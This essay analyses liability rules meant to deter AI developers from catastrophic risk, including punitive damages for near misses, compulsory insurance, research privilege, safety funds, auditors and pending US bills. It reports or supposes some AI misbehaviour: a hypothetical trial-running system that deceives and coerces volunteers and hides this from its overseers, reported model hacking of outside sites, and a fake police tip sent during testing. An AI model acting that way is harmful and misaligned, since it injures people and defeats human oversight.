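Finally, some harm is too great for any court to compensate. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At $3 million each, about the average asbestos trial award in the early 2000s, the damages would come to $3 trillion, nearly three times the $1.1 trillion that American property and casualty insurers held in 2023 to cover all unexpected losses. In a worse disaster the courts might stop working, and after human extinction no one would be left to sue. Liability gives a developer no additional reason to avoid such an outcome. The prospect of dying with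 everyone else ought to frighten its managers more than any lawsuit, but a manager who believes a rival will take the same risk anyway may see little point in holding back.

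## Which liability rules could change an AI developer's conduct before a disaster?

Ordinary liability gives a developer too little reason to avoid a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth. The rules most likely to help are those that make the developer pay for the risk while the company can still reduce it, through an insurance premium, a fee or damages for a smaller accident. Nearly all of these rules are still proposals, and all of them require someone outside the company who can judge how dangerous its systems are.

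### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes a way around the judgment-proof problem. When an AI system causes a smaller accident in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would make the developer pay the victims compensation for their injuries, plus punitive damages based on the larger risk.

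Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from the humans in charge. The volunteers fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system was safe, and could not have known that the system's dishonesty would be exposed by one drug trial rather than by something much worse.

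Suppose a new system has a 1% chance of causing an accident that victims can sue over, and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss that nobody could pay. The expected uncollectible loss is 0.01% of $1 trillion, or $100 million. The developer has only a 1% chance of facing the smaller lawsuit, so for its expected payment to equal $100 million, the damages in that lawsuit must be $100 million divided by 1%, or $10 billion.

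Weil's rule could change what the developer does. Suppose the developer has $20 billion to lose and could spend $30 million to cut the chance of a catastrophe from 0.01% to 0.005%. Under ordinary liability, the precaution lowers its expected loss by only $1 million, so it declines. Under Weil's rule, the precaution also cuts the damages for a smaller accident from $10 billion to $5 billion, provided the court recognizes the lower risk. If the smaller accident has a 1% chance of happening, that saves the developer an expected $50 million, so it takes the precaution.

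Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a formula for what each victim would receive:

*S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)*

Here *N* is the expected loss no court could collect, *C<sub>P</sub>* is the victim's own loss, and *C<sub>T</sub>* is the total loss the developer should have expected to be sued for. *E<sub>P</sub>* measures how much preventing this kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the victim's risk also halve the catastrophic risk, *E<sub>P</sub>* is 1, and if they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. *E<sub>A</sub>* is the average of this measure across all the injuries the system might cause.

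Weil is inconsistent about *C<sub>T</sub>*, defining it in terms of expected harm but later suggesting that it be estimated from the harm the system has actually done. Suppose the smaller accident does $50 million of damage, and the expected damage was 1% of that, or $500,000. The formula gives $10 billion with the expected damage, but only $100 million with the actual damage. In the second case, the developer would expect to pay just $1 million for a $100 million risk.

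Weil's figures for the drug trial have the same problem. A hundred volunteers lose $100,000 each, and they share $2 billion in punitive damages because the system had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. That sum makes the developer bear the full risk only if the trial was certain to go wrong. If the trial had a 10% chance of going wrong, the damages should have been $20 billion.

### Would courts award $10 billion, and could the developer pay?

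Under current law, American courts would probably not award punitive damages based on a disaster that did not happen, and Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that no court has done so. Courts allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards more than nine times the victim's loss would be constitutional. Punitive damages of $10 billion for a $50 million accident would be 200 times the loss.

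Weil therefore expects legislatures to be more receptive than judges. Developers would also know about a statutory rule in advance, whereas a court can announce one only after an accident. A statute could remove the recklessness requirement but not the constitutional limit.

OpenAI could probably pay $10 billion, about ten weeks of its revenue, with investors' help, and Alphabet or Microsoft could pay it easily. But the sum grows quickly if the smaller accident is less likely.

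| Chance of the smaller accident | Punitive damages needed | What a developer with $20 billion would expect to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 1% | $10 billion | $100 million |
| 0.1% | $100 billion | $20 million |
| 0.01% | $1 trillion | $2 million |

The proposal therefore works only if a dangerous system is much more likely to cause a modest accident than a catastrophe, as Weil accepts. There have already been some warnings. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that AI companies have disclosed several cases in which their most advanced models hacked outside companies and government websites. But a near miss that injures nobody produces no lawsuit, and so no punitive damages. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent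 blame unclear*, 2026), but it is hard to see who could have recovered much in damages.

A developer might also prevent the warnings without preventing the disaster, for example by training a system out of the small deceptions that people catch. Weil addresses this with the last term of the formula, which reduces the damages for accidents that have little to do with the catastrophic risk, so that preventing them saves the developer little. But nobody yet knows how to measure that term reliably.

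Estimating *N* is hard too. Weil suggests listing the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then testing whether it is capable of each and how likely it would be to try. Experts for each side would argue over the results in front of a jury. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Weil said that inaccurate jury awards are acceptable as long as they are not biased in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. This argument is weaker when awards approach the company's worth. A company that owes twice its assets cannot pay the excess, so verdicts that are too high do not make up for those that are too low.

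### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance makes a developer pay for a risk as soon as it releases a system, whether or not anything goes wrong. By putting a price on the danger, the premium also makes it hard for managers to overlook. PG&E's engineers ranked repairs without counting what a fire would cost the company in court, and a premium for each power line would have given them a figure for that cost. Texas oil producers broke fewer rules once they had to insure.

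Weil would make the required insurance coverage rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm the model could do, and the developer could release it only after persuading an insurer to cover that harm at an affordable price or persuading investors to put up the money. This would help with developers who underestimate the danger, since the insurer would make its own estimate.

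Trout takes the nuclear industry as a model in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). *Catastrophic Liability* explains that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance and caps their liability at the most the industry can insure. Each operator buys a policy for its own plant. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, all the operators share the excess up to the cap, so each has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. California's utilities had no such arrangement before 2019, and they learned little from each other's fires.

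Trout would make AI developers strictly liable for catastrophic accidents up to a limit, and require them to insure against that liability. He expects insurers to study the risks, monitor their customers and lobby for stricter safety rules. But he does not think insurance can replace regulation.

Weil opposes the cap. He argues that the law can relieve a nuclear plant's owner of liability for the largest losses because regulators know how to make the plant safe. Because nobody knows how to write safety rules for very capable AI systems, he thinks their developers should bear as much of the risk as possible.

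A liability cap would weaken deterrence only for companies with more to lose than the cap. In the example of a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion loss, a developer with $20 billion to lose expects to pay $2 million with or without a $20 billion cap. For a developer with $400 billion to lose, the cap reduces the expected payment from $40 million to $2 million. Even $40 million is far below the $100 million expected loss, and the premium for a $20 billion insurance policy would reflect only 2% of that loss. Nuclear insurance policies are often smaller. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes an international convention that provides for at least €1.5 billion per accident, less than half of it from private insurers.

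A government could charge developers for the rest. In a second 2024 paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the state act as insurer of last resort and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. In the example, the fee would be about $100 million. The state could charge it before any accident, whereas Weil's punitive damages depend on a smaller accident happening first.

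It would still depend on a good estimate of the danger, and so would private insurance. Developers would tend to buy from whichever insurer thought the risk was lowest. An insurer that charged too little for a 0.01% risk would probably look right for decades, much as PG&E's planners did. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* adds that insurers and developers may disagree about what counts as an AI incident. Weil replies that insurers are in business to be cautious, and that any other policy also has to estimate the risk. That is true, but an insurer with limited assets can also be judgment-proof, so a regulator would have to check that it could pay.

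California and New York generally do not let companies insure against punitive damages, so lawmakers there would have to change that rule before insurance premiums could reflect the risk of such damages.

Sharing the cost among developers could also backfire. Cigarette companies had a common interest in limiting their liability, and some allegedly threatened Liggett over its safer cigarette. AI developers that shared each other's losses might push each other to be careful or to keep quiet about risks.

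### Keeping safety research out of court

Asbestos and cigarette companies avoided or suppressed research partly because sick people could use it against them. The law could remove that motive by protecting some safety research from use in lawsuits, as it already does in other fields. Crash victims cannot use the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board as evidence in a suit for damages, and a 2005 law protects the reports that hospitals send to patient safety organizations. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could send the results of a dangerous-capability test to a regulator without giving future plaintiffs evidence of fault.

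Such a rule could also hide what victims need to know. Lawsuits uncovered the asbestos industry's letters and Liggett's memo on "infinite liability," and a company could try to protect documents like these by labeling them safety research. The law could limit this abuse by protecting only the report, so that courts could still see the underlying test records and emails. It could also withdraw protection from a company that found a danger and released the model without addressing it. But each added exception will make cautious lawyers trust the protection less.

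The protection also conflicts with Weil's proposal, which needs test results to set the damages. In the AXRP interview, Weil suggests partly solving this by testing the system again after the accident to find out how much worse the accident could have been. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model, whereas PG&E had no record of when anyone had last examined its broken hook. For this to work, the law would have to require developers to keep the evidence. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, told the Senate that developers should preserve the written reasoning their AI agents produce, which can help trace what went wrong.

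### A fund for certified developers

California's wildfire fund gives better protection to utilities that have a safety certificate. A similar fund for AI would give developers an immediate reward for precautions that might otherwise benefit them only in an unlikely disaster. It could also pay victims faster than bankruptcy proceedings would.

The certificate would have to be demanding, because the fund would weaken deterrence. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe larger than that. Its expected loss is $500 million. If the fund covers everything above $10 billion, the developer's expected loss falls to $10 million, and the certificate has to replace the lost incentive. California approved its utilities' fire plans in 2020 despite finding serious deficiencies, even though engineers know how power lines should be maintained. Holding AI developers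 to a demanding standard would be harder, because experts do not agree on what safe practice is for advanced AI.

Regulators could require a new certificate for each major model and make the developer pay a substantial share of any loss. But it would be safer to begin with a fund that pays victims and then recovers the money from the developer, which would pay victims faster without protecting shareholders.

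### Safety rules and auditors

Some people in AI policy also support Shavell's case for regulating companies that could not pay for the harm they might do. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued in Lawfare in 2024 that lawsuits should mainly fill gaps until there are proper safety rules.

Weil thinks this gets the priorities wrong. Regulators know less than developers about how to make AI safe, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too loose. Rules can require established precautions, but they give companies little reason to discover better ones. Under strict liability, a company gains from any discovery that reduces the harm it will have to pay for.

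This is a good argument against rules that specify how to build a model, but a weaker one against rules that require a developer to test a model, report the results and wait if they are bad. Senate negotiators discussed a law of this kind in September 2026. According to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the government could also block unsafe models, but that the law would override state AI laws.

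Rules and lawsuits can support each other if the law makes clear that compliance does not prevent victims from suing. Weil points out that a company that breaks a safety regulation is usually automatically negligent, while ignoring voluntary guidelines is only evidence of negligence. A victim who could show that a developer had skipped a required test would not have to prove that a careful company would have run it.

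Outside auditors could help with both. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

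An insurer could base a premium on an audit report, but the report alone would not make a company act. PG&E hired a consultant who recommended testing its oldest towers, but the company did not test them.

The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), although Trump called it "morally binding." Senator Andy Kim warned at the Senate hearing that voluntary commitments could be "empty declarations." An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason not to upset it, as today's outside testers do. The audits would be more useful if a regulator or insurer received the full reports and the company could not dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome finding.

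### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered both expanding and limiting developers' liability. As of August 3, 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, was the only enacted law on the law firm Steptoe's (2026) list of selected AI bills. The table gives the latest reported stage of the main liability proposals.

| Proposal | Effect on liability | Stage |
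|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (Lummis) | Protects developers from some suits when licensed professionals use their AI | Introduced June 2025, sent to a Senate committee |
| AI LEAD Act (Hawley and Durbin) | Treats AI systems as products and lets victims sue in federal court | Introduced in 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Gives developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm and overrides some state laws | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
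| Hawley-Murphy bill | Makes developers and users liable for hacking by AI agents | Introduced around October 1, 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Makes developers liable for harm by their agents even if they took reasonable care | Discussion draft, October 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act would help victims with the kind of legal dispute that arose in the suits over chatbots. Courts would no longer have to decide whether AI is a product, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. Victims could sue over a defective design or a missing warning, and some claims would not require proof of fault, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A business that misused or modified the system could also be liable. The Act would not give a developer the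 money to pay for a catastrophe.

The two bills from October 2026 respond to a newer problem. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent acts on its own. Stanciuc reports that Weil told Bloomberg an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law." The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make a developer liable if it failed to put reasonable limits on its model's hacking skills. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would go further and impose strict liability.

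The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, argues for strict liability in a model bill on catastrophic harm. Its main reason is that only a few companies have the evidence about design and safety decisions, so victims cannot prove negligence. Strict liability spared PG&E's victims from having to prove negligence for property damage, but it did not make the company inspect its towers properly.

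### The case for limiting liability

Supporters of liability limits say that open-ended liability would discourage people from building and using valuable systems. In the 1980s several companies stopped making childhood vaccines because of lawsuits, and Congress moved most claims to a fund financed by a tax on each dose. AI may likewise bring large benefits that its developers cannot charge for. Suppose releasing a model would earn the developer $1 billion, bring other people $5 billion in benefits and do $2 billion in expected harm. Society would gain $4 billion from the release, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $1 billion, so it would not release the model.

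Weil would solve this with subsidies. If the government paid the developer $1.5 billion for the model's wider benefits, the developer would release it and still have a reason to reduce the harm. The government would have to estimate those benefits and fund the payments, and subsidizing companies as rich as Google might be politically difficult.

Cynthia Lummis, the Republican senator behind the RISE Act, argues that predictable rules encourage safer development. In her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), she says the bill does not grant blanket immunity. It covers only errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI at work, and PYMNTS reports that the developer must first publish a description of the model and its key design specifications. The bill divides responsibility reasonably for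 errors that a doctor can catch. However, it would do little about catastrophes, and publishing information about a model does not make it safe.

Investors would also demand a higher return from a company that one verdict could ruin, as they did with PG&E. Careful developers might pay more too, because investors often cannot tell which developers are careful. Startups would suffer most, because Alphabet could cover a $10 billion insurance requirement itself, while a small company would have to find an insurer. If the requirement applied only to models with dangerous capabilities, as Weil proposes, it would not cover most startups. The Future of Life Institute adds that large developers already push risks onto small companies by contract, and its companion model bill would void such terms.

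Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could cost customers more than the added safety is worth. Many people already have insurance that pays for their injuries, so if developers must insure against the same injuries, customers pay for the cover twice. His argument is more persuasive for common accidents than for catastrophes, which ordinary policies often exclude.

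Several Republican senators also worry about falling behind China. Weil concedes that American lawsuits cannot stop development from moving abroad, and that the obvious remedy, a treaty requiring the two countries to enforce each other's court judgments, may not be feasible.

The Trump administration has supported both sides of this debate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that AI's creators should be "liable for what they build and generate." But a federal policy framework summarized by The Fulcrum advises Congress to avoid open-ended liability and not to hold developers responsible when someone else misuses their tools. That exemption would shield a developer whose model a terrorist used to make a biological weapon, which is one of the disasters that AI executives say they fear.
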